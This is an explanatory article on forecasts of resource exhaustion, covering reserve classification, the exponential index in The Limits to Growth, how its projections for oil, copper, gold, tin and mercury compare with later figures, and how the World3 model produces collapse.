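# Forecasts of resource exhaustion and their outcomes, from The Limits to Growth to peak oil

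## What it means to run out of a resource

A forecast of resource exhaustion estimates when an economy will run short of something it takes from the earth, usually a fuel or a metal. Such forecasts go back at least to 1798, when Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman and economist, argued that food production could not keep pace with population. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's growth would end as its coal ran out. In *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*, a defence of economic growth, Crawford traces the worry from Malthus and Jevons through decades of oil scares to the 1970s, when it became strong again.

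Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) wrote the best-known book of that decade, *The Limits to Growth*, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for the Club of Rome, an informal group of about seventy scientists, economists and industrialists. *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model of the world to argue that growth in population and industry would end within a hundred years if existing trends continued. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had published *The Population Bomb* in 1968, shared their alarm. The economist Julian Simon thought they were all wrong, and in 1980 he and Ehrlich bet on the future prices of five metals. The central figure in oil forecasting is M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell who in 1956 expected American oil output to peak by about 1970. From the 1990s, oil-industry veterans such as Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère extended his method to the whole world.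 A newer version of the argument is about whether shortages of material would halt an AI economy in which robots build factories and more robots.

Forecasters and their critics did not all mean the same thing by "running out" or count the same stock.

### Reserves and resources

The amount of copper that mining companies can sell at a profit is far smaller than the amount that exists. Vincent McKelvey, director of the United States Geological Survey (USGS), proposed a way to distinguish the two in an article in early 1972, and the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of America's federal land, recommended it to minerals specialists and others. The standard version is a chart with two axes, published in the U.S. Bureau of Mines and USGS's *Principles of a Resource/Reserve Classification For Minerals* (1980).

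One axis is profit and the other is geological certainty. Geologists call a deposit measured when their drill holes are close enough together for them to know its size, shape and metal content well. They call it indicated when the holes are further apart, and inferred when they assume that the ore continues beyond the places they have sampled. The least certain deposits are undiscovered ones, which geologists expect to find in known mining districts or merely suspect elsewhere.

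| | Measured or indicated | Inferred | Undiscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profitable now | Reserves | Inferred reserves | Undiscovered resources |
| Borderline | Marginal reserves | Inferred marginal reserves | Undiscovered resources |
| Unprofitable now | Subeconomic resources | Inferred subeconomic resources | Undiscovered resources |

Reserves are the part of a deposit that geologists have identified and that a company could extract profitably at present prices with present methods. Resources include reserves, undiscovered deposits, and known deposits that are not yet profitable to extract. Rock so poor that nobody expects to profit from it, now or later, does not count as a resource.

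Reserves are the ore that has been measured and can be mined at a profit, and their size changes over time. Drilling adds to them by confirming ore that had only been inferred. A higher price, or a cheaper way of crushing and treating rock, adds ore that was previously unprofitable to mine, and a fall in price does the reverse. Mining reduces reserves, but over any long period it is only one of the things that change the total.

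Copper shows how much estimates of a resource can change. According to the USGS, world reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since extracted about 712 million tonnes, two and a half times that amount, yet reserves in 2024 were 980 million tonnes. Companies must have added some 1.4 billion tonnes to reserves since 1970. Extraction since 1970 and 2024 reserves together come to about 1.7 billion tonnes, more than the 1.6 billion that geologists in 1970 estimated for all copper resources, including undiscovered ones.

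Some of this growth reflects higher prices. *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025) reports that copper reserves tripled between 1995 and 2023, while yearly mine output rose from 10.5 to 23 million tonnes. The price of copper also roughly doubled after inflation between the 1990s and the 2020s, which made poorer rock worth mining. Rising reserves are therefore good evidence that a forecast exhaustion date was wrong, but weaker evidence that the metal has become easier to get.

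Dividing a mineral's reserves by yearly output gives a misleading countdown to exhaustion, because companies have little reason to prove ore far in advance. Proving that ore exists costs money, and a tonne that nobody will mine for forty years earns nothing in the meantime. According to *Imperfect Measures*, a draft chapter on mineral scarcity published by the International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), many mining industries lose interest in proving more once they have 20 to 30 years of output in reserve. The USGS describes reserves as a "working inventory". If that is right, the ratio of reserves to yearly output should fluctuate rather than fall steadily, and copper's has. Figures from the International Copper Association (2018), a trade body that drew on USGS data, put the ratio at 38 years in 1950, which as a countdown would have meant running out in 1988. The same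 figures put it at 61 years in 1975, 26 in 2000 and about 40 in 2017. The output and reserves that Flanagan (2026) gives for 2025 in *Copper* work out at 43 years.

Crawford's first criticism of shortage predictions is that they often rely on proven reserves, which can grow. This is true of many forecasts but not all, since Meadows and colleagues also repeated their calculations with five times the known reserves.

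Resource estimates also change, so they are not a fixed basis for calculating when a mineral will run out. Tilton (2019), in *Our mental models of mineral depletion*, notes that the USGS estimate for copper rose from 2.3 billion tonnes in 2000 to 5.6 billion tonnes within two decades. (The larger figure includes about 0.6 billion tonnes already mined.) The estimate also excludes copper below set depths. For porphyry deposits, the large low-grade bodies that supply most copper, geologists count only what lies within one kilometre of the surface, because conventional mining is rarely profitable below that. Better deep mining would therefore raise the estimate even though the amount of copper in the ground had not changed.

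### Four meanings of running out

Someone who says the world is running out of copper may mean that none will be left, that yearly output will peak and then fall, that each tonne will permanently cost more, or that supply has stopped for a while.

Physical exhaustion, which the phrase "running out" suggests, is the least likely outcome for a mineral. Tilton argues that the cost of extracting silver would drive away every buyer long before the last ounce was mined. Even the pessimistic simulations of 1972 followed this pattern. In the chromium simulation, mining stopped with about 5 percent of the original supply still in the ground. The convincing cases of physical exhaustion involve living things. Crawford mentions silphium, a plant that the Romans used as food and medicine and apparently wiped out in the first century BC.

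Yearly output of a resource peaks long before the resource runs out. On a Hubbert curve, the bell-shaped path that Hubbert drew for oil, the peak comes when about half of the total is still underground. Output can also peak because demand falls, not only because of geology. British coal production declined as the country moved to oil and gas, with coal still in the ground. A peak therefore proves scarcity only if a loss of demand can be ruled out.

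Most resource economists care about running out in the sense of a lasting rise in real cost, which they usually measure by the real price, meaning the price corrected for general inflation. Costs go up as companies work through the best deposits and come down as they learn to find and process ore more cheaply. Adelman, in *Mineral depletion, with special reference to petroleum*, describes the price as the outcome of a tug-of-war between these two forces and calls mineral resources "inexhaustible". That is too strong, because nothing guarantees that new knowledge will keep offsetting depletion, as Tilton, who broadly shares Adelman's approach, also says. Prices also leave out pollution that mining firms do not pay for. Their great merit is that they give warning. If a fixed stock ran out with no rise in cost, an economy could run at full speed until the day it stopped, whereas costs that rise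 slowly for decades leave people time to find substitutes.

The central claim about resources in *The Limits to Growth* was that most of the important nonrenewable ones would be "extremely costly" in a hundred years if demand kept growing exponentially. Meadows and colleagues did not write that the metals would be gone.

Temporary interruptions in supply are common and have little to do with how much of a resource is in the ground. In 1973 the main oil exporters cut output and embargoed the United States and the Netherlands. In 2010 China restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals that electronics makers need, and prices jumped. In the first seven months of 2025 Indonesia's copper output fell by almost a third because the giant Grasberg mine produced less. Argus Media reported that world mine output still rose by 3.4 percent over the same months.

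Tilton finds that shortages of this sort rarely last more than a few years, because high prices draw in new suppliers. The supply weakness that causes them can last much longer. Philibert and Arndt count new rare-earth mines in several countries since 2010, but China still does 85 to 90 percent of the refining. To anyone watching prices, an interruption can look just like depletion while it lasts, and the oil shocks of the 1970s convinced many people that oil was running out. Meadows and colleagues had distinguished the two a year before the embargo, when they wrote that political trouble between producing and consuming countries might well arrive before the economic limit did.

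### Growth and doubling time

Most forecasts of exhaustion get their urgency from exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage each year. The doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by that percentage, so something that grows by 7 percent a year doubles in about ten years, and something that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35.

If the ground holds 100 tonnes of a mineral and people use 1 tonne a year, the mineral lasts a century. If use starts at 1 tonne but grows by 7 percent a year, people take about 14 tonnes in the first decade, 27 in the second and 53 in the third, and they finish the deposit in the 31st year. If explorers then double the original stock to 200 tonnes, it lasts only about nine years longer, until about year 40. Even 1,000 tonnes would be gone after 63 years at the same rate of growth.

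This is why Meadows and colleagues said that exact figures for the earth's limits hardly matter. They illustrated the point with a French children's riddle about a water lily that doubles in size every day and covers a pond in thirty days, so half the pond is still clear on the twenty-ninth day.

Tilton calculates that at current rates of mining, copper reserves would last about 40 years, copper resources a little over 300, and, in the extreme case, all the copper in the earth's crust about 84 million. If mining grew by 2 percent a year, the copper in the crust would last only 723 years.

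The arithmetic is correct, but a forecast that barely depends on the size of the stock depends almost entirely on the growth rate, and nobody can be sure of a growth rate over fifty years, let alone seven centuries. World copper mining grew by about 2.8 percent a year between 1995 and 2023, a rate at which output doubles every 25 years. At half that rate, it would double every 50 years.

### Burning oil and keeping copper

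Petrol can be burned only once, but copper wire in a building carries current for decades and can be melted down and reused when the building is demolished. The oil consumed in a year is therefore destroyed, while most of the copper has only moved from mines to cities.

The International Copper Association's *Stocks and Flows* estimates that two-thirds of all the copper produced in the last hundred years is still in use, based on a model by the Fraunhofer Institute, a German research organisation. By the same model, about 23 million tonnes went into new products in 2020 and 14 million tonnes reached the end of their working life, so the stock in use grew by more than 9 million tonnes.

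Even so, recyclers recovered about 6 million of the 14 million tonnes of copper that left use. The rest stayed in disused cables, went to landfill or was unaccounted for in the statistics. Tilton would call that a matter of cost, since the atoms are all still on the planet, but a tonne scattered through a landfill may be harder to recover than a tonne in ordinary ore. Recycling also lags behind demand in a growing economy, because today's scrap comes from the smaller sales of thirty or forty years ago. It now covers about a third of copper use, and Philibert and Arndt do not expect that share to rise until demand levels off.

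Because of this difference, a slowdown in copper mining would limit new construction but leave the existing grid working, while a slowdown in oil production would affect drivers as soon as stored supplies ran low.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be right about one thing and wrong about another, so it should be judged separately on its date, its quantity, its causal mechanism, and whether its author offered it as a prediction or as an "if, then" scenario.

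A forecast's date, if it has one, is the easiest part to check. In 1924 the geologist Ira Joralemon predicted that the world's copper supply would last hardly twenty years, but it had not run out by 1944. In 1972 Meadows and colleagues predicted that the limits to growth would be reached within a hundred years, so their forecast cannot be judged by its date alone before 2072.

A forecast passes the test on quantity if the forecaster named something that others can measure, such as barrels a year or dollars a tonne after inflation. "Extremely costly" gives no figure, so readers have to decide what would count.

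A correct forecast shows foresight rather than luck if it also gets the mechanism right. Jevons thought British growth would falter for lack of coal, and he saw no hope in other fuels or in imports. Coal output did eventually fall, but he gets little credit for predicting this because other fuels had replaced coal and the economy kept growing.

People disagree most about how to judge conditional forecasts. *The Limits to Growth* begins its conclusions with "If the present growth trends" and describes its graphs as indications of how the system tends to behave, and as "prediction" only in a very limited sense. But it also calls collapse the most probable result of those trends and urges the world to act, which a thought experiment alone would not justify. A fair assessment of a conditional forecast starts with whether the condition held. If people changed course, the absence of a collapse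 doesn't refute the forecast. It counts against a scenario if growth continued for years much as assumed and the shortage still didn't appear when the curves showed it would.

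## Dividing known reserves by growing consumption

Of the "if, then" calculations in *The Limits to Growth*, critics most often quote a table covering sixteen metals and three fuels. Meadows and colleagues took the data from the US Bureau of Mines' 1970 *Mineral Facts and Problems*. They divided each resource's known reserves by one year's world consumption to get the static index, the number of years the reserves would last if consumption never changed. The index was 31 years for petroleum, 36 for copper, 11 for gold and 2,300 for coal.

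However, the Bureau expected consumption of every resource on the list to keep growing, at average rates from 1.1 percent a year for tin to 6.4 percent for aluminium. Meadows and colleagues therefore added an exponential index, which is how long known reserves would last if consumption kept growing at the Bureau's average rate. This reduced the estimated life of known reserves from 31 years to 20 for petroleum and from 2,300 years to 111 for coal. They then repeated the calculation with five times the known reserves, to allow for discoveries, and found that petroleum would last 50 years.

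### How the exponential index works

The formula needs only the static index, s, and the growth rate, r, written as a decimal. It is easiest to count in units of the present year's consumption, so that the reserves equal s units. If consumption grows continuously at rate r, then after t years it runs at e^(rt) units a year, where e is the constant 2.718. Total consumption between now and year T is (e^(rT) − 1)/r units, and the reserves are gone when that total reaches s:

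(e^(rT) − 1) / r = s

e^(rT) = rs + 1

T = ln(rs + 1) / r

Here ln is the natural logarithm, the inverse of the exponential function. For petroleum, r is 0.039 and s is 31, so rs + 1 is 2.209. Its logarithm is 0.793, and dividing by 0.039 gives 20.3 years. With five times the reserves, s becomes 155, rs + 1 becomes 7.045, and the answer is 50.1 years.

When reserves are small compared with consumption, the formula gives almost the same answer as plain division, so the estimate for gold falls only from 11 years to 9. When reserves are large, their size has little effect on the answer. At 3.9 percent annual growth, oil consumption grows fivefold in 41 years, so having five times as much oil adds at most 41 years, regardless of the initial amount. For any resource and any steady growth rate, multiplying the stock by five adds no more time than consumption takes to grow fivefold, even at the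 far higher rates that some writers expect of an economy driven by AI.

The Bureau also gave high and low growth rates, which for petroleum were 4.9 and 2.9 percent. At those rates, known reserves would run out in 19 to 22 years. With five times the reserves, the range widens to between 44 and 59 years, so the estimate depends more on the assumed growth rate when reserves are larger.

Three rows of the table contain errors too large to come from rounding. Mercury's exponential index is 13 years, the same as its static index, which is impossible if consumption grows. The formula gives 11 years, and with fivefold reserves it gives 38 years rather than the table's 41. Cobalt's exponential index should be 65 years, not 60. For the platinum metals, the online transcription from Dartmouth College Library has a static index of 13 years, but the 47 and 85 years in the later columns are correct only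 if the static index is 130.

### Five resources since 1970

If the count starts in 1970, the year of the Bureau's data, fifteen of the nineteen dates for known reserves have passed. Eight of the dates based on five times those reserves have also passed, although the world still produces all eight resources: gold (1999), mercury (2011), silver (2012), copper (2018), natural gas (2019), petroleum and zinc (2020), and aluminium (2025).

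The table below compares five of the resources with later figures, in metric units.

| | Reserves in 1970 | Extracted since | Latest reserves | Date with known reserves | Date with fivefold reserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petroleum | 455 billion barrels | about 1.4 to 1.5 trillion | 1.57 trillion | 1990 | 2020 |
| Copper | 280 million tonnes | 712 million | 980 million | 1991 | 2018 |
| Gold | 11,000 tonnes | at least 90,000 | 66,000 | 1979 | 1999 |
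| Tin | 4.4 million tonnes | about 14 million | over 6 million | 1985 | 2031 |
| Mercury | 115,000 tonnes | yearly output down from about 8,900 to 210 | no estimate (resources 600,000) | 1983 | 2011 |

*The Limits of The Limits to Growth*, a 2012 Reason article by the science journalist Ronald Bailey, puts oil production since 1972 at nearly 1 trillion barrels. For 2025, Rigzone's *OPEC Report Shows Oil Demand Reached Over 105MMBpd in 2025* gives crude output of 74.85 million barrels a day, or 27 billion a year. *Global energy demand continued to rise last year* (2026), from BOFIT, a research institute of the Bank of Finland, gives total oil consumption for the same year of 103 million barrels a day, or 38 billion a year. Fourteen more years at roughly those rates bring the estimated total to 1.4 or 1.5 trillion barrels, more than three times the reserves of 1970.

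The reserve figure comes from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, as cited in BB.LV's *Oil Exists* (2026). It deserves some caution because OPEC's members hold 79 percent of the world total, according to S&P Global's *OPEC nudges up global oil reserves estimate, despite capex fears* (2025), and outsiders can check few of their numbers. But even if today's reserves were half what OPEC reports, the oil already extracted plus remaining reserves would be nearly five times the 1970 figure.

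Gold has outlasted its projected exhaustion date by the widest margin. Porter, Amey and George (2007), in *Gold Statistics*, list world output of about 12,480 tonnes for the five years from 2002 to 2006, which is more than all the reserves in the 1972 table. Annual output then rose to 3,300 tonnes in 2025, and Sheaffer (2026), in *Gold*, puts reserves at 66,000 tonnes, or 20 years of mining at that rate. Gold also shows a problem with treating consumption as loss, because the growth rate in the table included gold that people were expected to hoard, and hoarded gold is not used up.

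Tin came closest to the assumptions. Its static index implies that the world used about 257,000 tonnes a year around 1970, and *Tin* (Friedline, 2026) estimates mine output in 2025 at 290,000 tonnes. If output stayed near 250,000 tonnes a year between those dates, miners have extracted about 14 million tonnes, three times the reserves that were supposed to run out in 1985. Adding today's reserves gives about 20 million tonnes, slightly less than five times the 1970 reserves. The exhaustion date calculated for fivefold reserves, 2031, is still ahead, and today's reserves would last about 21 years at the present rate of mining.

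Meadows and colleagues cited a 500 percent rise in mercury's price over twenty years as a sign that the resources with the shortest indices were already becoming scarce. Mercury output has fallen by about 98 percent, but this does not confirm the forecast, because demand collapsed and the remaining resources would last for centuries. Sheaffer (2026), in *Mercury*, attributes the decline in use to the metal's toxicity. Digital thermometers and LED lamps replaced products that contained it, chemical plants switched to other processes, and the United States and Europe banned exports.

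### Bigger reserves and slower growth

The exponential index assumes a fixed stock and a given rate of growth in consumption, and both assumptions turned out to be wrong for petroleum and copper. Replacing one assumption at a time with the actual figure shows how much each contributed to the error.

The recalculation replaces the original reserves with everything extracted since 1970 plus today's reserves. The new totals are about 3 trillion barrels of oil, 6.6 times the original figure, and 1.7 billion tonnes of copper, six times the original. It also replaces the original growth rates with the average rate between the yearly consumption implied by the 1972 table and the latest figure. Oil consumption rose from 14.7 billion barrels a year to about 38 billion, or 1.7 percent a year instead of the original 3.9. Copper consumption rose from 7.8 million tonnes a year to the 23 million that Flanagan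 reports for 2025, or 2 percent a year instead of 4.6.

| Assumptions | Petroleum | Copper |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 reserves, projected growth | 20 years (1990) | 21 years (1991) |
| 1970 reserves, actual growth | 25 years (1995) | 27 years (1997) |
| Actual stock, projected growth | 56 years (2026) | 52 years (2022) |
| Actual stock, actual growth | 88 years (2058) | 84 years (2054) |

The bottom row is useful for measuring the error, which is 68 years for petroleum, but it is no more a forecast than the top row, because reserves will change again. Correcting only the growth rate accounts for 5 of those years, and correcting only the stock accounts for 36. The other 27 appear only when both are corrected, because slower growth adds far more time when the stock is large. The split for copper is similar, with 6 years from growth, 31 from the stock and 26 from the combination.

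These figures depend somewhat on definitions. If the 2025 figure included only crude oil, and not the other liquid fuels in BOFIT's total, oil's growth rate would fall to about 1.1 percent, but correcting growth alone would still add only 6 years. Copper consumption in 1970 also appears to have included some recycled metal, so mining probably grew a little faster than 2 percent.

The table was roughly right about how long it would take to pump the 455 billion barrels of oil in known reserves. Production averaged about 25 billion barrels a year in the four decades after 1972, and less than that at the start, so the world must have finished pumping that amount around 1990 or soon after, about when the table showed known reserves running out. But by then companies had proved far more oil than they had pumped.

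The fivefold column, by contrast, failed because it assumed that consumption would keep compounding at rates that, by 2025, would have required 340 million barrels of oil a day and 97 million tonnes of copper a year. Its allowance for discoveries was fairly realistic, even slightly low for oil and copper. At the actual growth rates, fivefold reserves of either would have lasted about 76 years, until 2046, instead of running out in 2020 for oil and 2018 for copper.

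Those growth rates were the Bureau's projections, so they can be checked as forecasts. Actual growth in oil, copper and gold consumption fell below the Bureau's low estimates, and mercury consumption shrank. Only tin stayed within its projected range, which started at zero. The Bureau may not have intended its projections to cover half a century, but Meadows and colleagues extended them for as long as each calculation required, including 173 years for iron when they assumed five times the known reserves.

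### Did the book predict exhaustion?

In written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Bailey (2004) said that, by the book's projections, 1992 was the year when the world would finish off its known oil, gas, copper, tin, gold and zinc. In a later article in Reason, he also went through the static index and concluded that most of the resources he named should have been used up before the end of the twentieth century. He did include the fivefold figures in that article, presenting them as dates that were about to arrive. The Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg has also treated the table as a set of failed predictions.

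Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, rejected this reading in a 1995 column that her institute's website later reposted (Meadows 2012). She was answering the journalist Gregg Easterbrook, who had written that the book projected the exhaustion of petroleum by the 1990s. She wrote that the book made "no absolute predictions", only "if, then" statements, and that even its pessimistic scenarios did not have oil running out by that date.

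She was right on the narrow point. The 20 years for petroleum applied to known reserves, and the next column showed 50 years for a larger stock. Directly after discussing the two indices, Meadows and colleagues also wrote that actual availability would depend on "factors much more complicated" than either. Bailey's testimony kept the word "known" but left out the larger stock and the warning, both of which change what the dates mean.

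The book's wording invited the mistake, though. It called the exponential index the "probable lifetime" of each resource, assuming that growth continued, and said that copper "would actually last only 21 years at the present rate of growth". It then concluded from the figures that growing use greatly shortened the time for which large-scale economic growth could rely on these materials. The word "probable" was unnecessary if the aim was only to illustrate compound growth.

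The "if, then" defence also works better for the growth rate than for the size of the stock. Societies can change how fast their consumption grows, so a forecaster can reasonably say what will happen if they don't. The size of the stock is a fact about the earth and about mining, so an estimate of it is either right or wrong. Jay Forrester, the MIT professor who built the prototype of the book's world model, seems to have conceded part of this when Bailey interviewed him around 1990. Bailey quotes him as saying, "I think we stressed the physical resources side a little too much."

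### The chromium simulation

Meadows and colleagues demonstrated a better method than the index on chromium, which has one of the longest static indices in the table. The world had 775 million tonnes in known reserves and mined 1.85 million tonnes a year, enough for about 420 years at that rate. If consumption grew by 2.6 percent a year, the reserves would last 95 years, or 154 years if they were five times as large. Even with perfect recycling from 1970 onward, a shortage would come after 235 years, when a single year's demand would exceed the entire original reserve.

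They then simulated a resource of this kind with a model that included ore grades, mining costs, new technology, substitution and how buyers respond to price. This model was separate from World3, the model of the world economy, which treats all nonrenewable resources as one. In the simulation, consumption at first grows exponentially while the price stays low, because better technology lets miners work poorer ore. Eventually costs rise faster than technology can reduce them. The price climbs, slowly and then steeply, and buyers use less chromium or switch to other metals. Mining falls to almost nothing after 125 years, in about 2095.

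Doubling the initial reserves lengthened the period of use by only 20 years, to 145, whereas the simple formula would have added 25. So even a model that included prices and substitution led to the book's main conclusion, that extra reserves add little time when consumption grows exponentially. This was partly because the modellers assumed that technology would fall behind. Their disagreement with resource economists is over whether it must.

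Neither date can be tested yet, and chromium's price cannot show in the meantime whether the simulation is right, because the simulation's early phase shows decades of cheap, plentiful metal, and an economist who expected no shortage would predict the same.

The same is largely true of the "extremely costly" claim, which has a 2072 deadline. Meadows and colleagues said it would hold even under the most optimistic assumptions about discoveries, technology, substitution and recycling, as long as demand kept growing exponentially. Copper and oil use have both kept growing, but at less than half the projected rates. At 2 percent annual growth, copper consumption in 2072 would be about 7.7 times its 1970 level, compared with about 109 times at the table's 4.6 percent. If nobody tried to mine that much copper, there would be no way to tell whether the price would have become extreme.

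## How the World3 model produces a collapse

The chromium simulation covered only one metal and could not show the rest of the economy collapsing. For that, Meadows and colleagues used World3, a model of the world from 1900 to 2100 in which population, industry, farming, resources and pollution all affect one another. They outlined it in the 1972 book and published the equations in a 1974 technical report, *Dynamics of Growth in a Finite World*. The 1974 model differs slightly in its numbers and structure from the one used for the book, according to *The World3 model revisited in Python* from PyWorld3, one of several modern versions. Unless otherwise stated, the equations below come from the 1974 report and the runs from the 1972 book.

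### Five sectors and two growth loops

WorldDynamics, a version of World3 written in the programming language Julia, lists 149 numbered equations, nearly all of them in five sectors. The population sector divides people into four age groups. The capital sector covers factories, machines, and the schools, hospitals and other buildings that provide services. The agriculture sector covers farmland, its fertility, and inputs such as fertiliser. The resource sector combines all nonrenewable resources, from oil to tin, into a single stock, and the pollution sector does the same for all long-lived pollutants, from lead to pesticides.

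Growth comes from two feedback loops. People have children, who grow up and have children of their own. Factories make machines, and companies use some of those machines to build more factories. Population grows as long as births exceed deaths, and industrial capital grows as long as investment exceeds depreciation, the capital that wears out each year. *Numerical Optimization in System Dynamics Models* (Costa-Alves, Gourdain and Gallard, 2026) lists five loops that work against this growth: deaths, depreciation, soil erosion, pollution damage and resource depletion.

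Resource use depends on population and industrial output per person. As output per person rises, each person's use of resources climbs steeply and then levels off at seven times the 1970 world average, or about what an American used at the time. Meadows and colleagues took the shape of this curve from steel consumption in rich and poor countries. They also built in the fall in birth rates that usually follows industrialisation, with a delay of a generation or two.

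### How depletion shrinks industry

Depletion affects industry through one function, which gives the share of industrial capital needed to obtain resources for each fraction of the original stock remaining. This share stays at 5 percent until 40 percent of the stock is gone, then rises quickly. Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, explains that the flat part of the curve accounts for improvements in technology, and that the modellers based the curve on data such as US oil exploration costs.

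Capital that works in mines and oil fields cannot make anything else. If f is the share it takes up, and all capital is in use, then

industrial output = capital × (1 − f) / 3

A capital-output ratio of 3 means that it takes three dollars of capital to produce one dollar of output a year. Wolfram's *Industrial_Investment*, which documents a later version of the model, also lists an average capital life of 14 years and a 43 percent share of output for consumption. Farming and services get 10 percent each when food and services per person match what people at that income expect, which leaves 37 percent for investment in new industrial capital.

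Suppose an economy has 4,200 units of industrial capital. One-fourteenth of it, or 300 units, wears out each year. The table shows how much the economy can invest at different stages of depletion.

| Resources left | Share of capital obtaining resources | Industrial output | Investment | Change in capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent or more | 5 percent | 1,330 | 492 | +192 |
| 50 percent | 10 percent | 1,260 | 466 | +166 |
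| 40 percent | 20 percent | 1,120 | 414 | +114 |
| 30 percent | 50 percent | 700 | 259 | −41 |
| 20 percent | 70 percent | 420 | 155 | −145 |
| 10 percent | 90 percent | 140 | 52 | −248 |

In World3, industrial capital at first grows by 4.6 percent a year. Growth stops when the share of capital used to obtain resources reaches 42 percent, because investment then only replaces the capital that wears out. Industry shrinks from that point on, even though about a third of the resources were still in the ground when growth stopped.

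Food production also falls, because farms depend on industry. In the 1974 equations, 40 dollars of inputs per hectare each year triple the yield of unassisted land, and 1,000 dollars raise it tenfold, so a farm that loses its fertiliser and fuel also loses most of its harvest. The food shortage then worsens the industrial decline. When food per person falls to half the expected level, farming takes 20 percent of industrial output instead of 10, which leaves less for investment. Population keeps rising for a while because so many people are young, until hunger and failing health services push deaths above births.

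The decline is sudden because a growing economy passes quickly through the steep part of the curve. If resource use grew by 4 percent a year, the world would go from having half the stock left to a quarter in about nine years, and the share of capital needed to obtain resources would rise from 10 to 60 percent.

### The runs of 1972

In the standard run, Meadows and colleagues assumed that values and institutions would keep working as they had since 1900. They also assumed that the world had enough resources in 1970 to last 250 years at that year's rate of use, far longer than the static index for most of the resources in their own table. Industry grows, depletes the stock and collapses for the reasons just described. In the technical report's version of the run, industrial output per person peaks in about 2015 and population in about 2030.

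The same arithmetic as for the exponential index gives similar timing. If the world had a 250-year supply in 1970 and use grew by 4 percent a year, investment would stop covering depreciation in about 2021.

Meadows and colleagues then doubled the resources. By the same arithmetic, this delays the turning point by only 16 years, to about 2037, and in the simulation the extra growth causes a pollution crisis first. Pollution builds up faster than nature can absorb it, harvests fail and the death rate rises sharply. Pollution damages the soil well before it damages human health. In the 1974 equations, pollution at 20 times its 1970 level destroys 30 percent of the land's fertility each year but directly shortens lives by only 3 percent.

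The next run keeps the doubled resources and assumes that, from 1975, recycling cuts the newly mined material needed per unit of output to a quarter of its earlier level. *The Limits to Growth* calls both assumptions "more optimistic than realistic". Resource shortages no longer occur, but pollution still ends growth, and population falls to a lower level than before.

The modelers went on removing limits one at a time. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, farmland ran short. When they doubled crop yields as well, industry grew so much that total pollution rose again despite the controls. Perfect birth control instead of higher yields delayed the food crisis by about 20 years. With all these measures in place, growth still ended before 2100, in a simultaneous crisis of land, resources and pollution. They found no set of policies that avoided a collapse as long as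 population and capital were free to grow.

These runs are good evidence that solving one problem can expose another, but weaker evidence about which problem comes next, because the modellers knew much less about pollution than about mining. They described the link between pollution and life expectancy as "almost totally unknown" and based their curve on a best guess. When they tried other curves, however, the model's general behaviour stayed the same.

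### Certain to stop, at no particular time

Meadows and colleagues wrote that "the exact timing of these events is not meaningful" in the standard run. In the same paragraph, they said that if the world carried on as it was, population and industrial growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

*The Limits to Growth* said that growth would probably end sooner in reality than in the model, because the model used the most optimistic estimate in every doubtful case and left out wars and epidemics. The book compared the model to a ball thrown in the air. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, without knowing how high it will go or when it will land.

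The claim that growth would end "within the next century", by 2072, depended on the numbers used in the model. If the world had ten times the resources assumed in the standard run, resource use could grow by 4 percent a year until about 2076 before depletion stopped industrial growth. The claim therefore rested on pollution and food as well as resources, and so partly on guesswork about pollution.

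The book's warning also went further than its model could support. Meadows and colleagues said the runs were valid only up to the point where growth ends, because people would behave differently in a collapse and nobody knew how. Yet they called collapse the most probable outcome, a claim about what happens after that point.

### Data, prices and technology

In 1973 the economist William Nordhaus criticised Forrester's prototype, rather than World3 itself, in a paper called "World Dynamics: Measurement without Data". He complained that Forrester had not drawn a single relationship in the model from actual data, and showed that different assumptions about population, technology or substitution changed its behaviour dramatically. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had tested individual relationships against historical figures that reflected several causes at once.

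Nordhaus's criticism about data applies less to World3 than to World2, because *The Limits to Growth* plots steel use and birth rates against income for many countries. The criticism still applies to World3's pollution sector, and his point about substitution applies to both models.

None of World3's 149 equations contains a price, so buyers cannot react to prices as they did in the chromium simulation. Resource use depends only on population and industrial output per person, so people at a given level of income use as much when mining takes half of all industrial capital as when it takes 5 percent. Using less would not immediately reduce mining's share of capital either, because that share depends on how much of the resource stock is left, not on how much the economy extracts that year.

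World3's single resource stock arguably treats substitution generously. Turner points out that if industry can freely replace one resource with another, the right total is the sum of them all, but if it cannot, growth depends on whichever resource is scarcest. A 250-year supply is more plausible if resources are interchangeable. This addresses the criticism that World3 has no substitution between minerals, but not the criticism that nobody in the model economises when materials become expensive.

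The sharpest dispute was over how World3 treats technology. Meadows and colleagues wrote that the model has no single variable for it, because birth control pills and oil rigs affect different parts of the world system. They represented each new technology by changing a number in a year they chose. Later versions work in much the same way. In OpenModelica's *SystemDynamics.WorldDynamics.World3.Scenario 2*, the user doubles the resource stock and switches to a curve with lower extraction costs in 2002. Rising costs do not lead miners to look for better methods in that scenario.

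A group at the University of Sussex criticized World3 in *Models of Doom* (1973), in which Christopher Freeman called the model "Malthus with a computer". When the group reran it with technical progress continuing every year, this progress postponed the collapse indefinitely.

A single improvement has a very different effect on total material use from continuous improvement. If recycling cuts the need for new material to a quarter, but industry then grows by 4 percent a year, use returns to its old level after 35 years. If instead industry stays the same size and the material it needs falls by 2 percent every year, total future use is only about 50 times the present year's, however long industry lasts. For total use to stay limited while industry grows, the material needed per unit of output would have to fall faster than output rises.

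Meadows and colleagues had reasons to doubt that progress could continue like this. Each further improvement often costs more than the last. They cited a sugar-processing plant where removing all the organic waste from its water would cost 100 times as much as removing 30 percent. New technology also takes time to spread, and growth continues in the meantime. These are good reasons to expect diminishing returns from any one method, but they do not show that engineers will run out of new methods. World3 cannot settle whether they will, because its users enter the answer as an assumption.

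### Sensitivity to the numbers

Meadows and colleagues responded to the complaint that their data were poor by arguing that feedback structure matters much more than exact numbers. They wrote that large changes in the inputs could alter the date of a collapse but would not generally lead to a different kind of behaviour.

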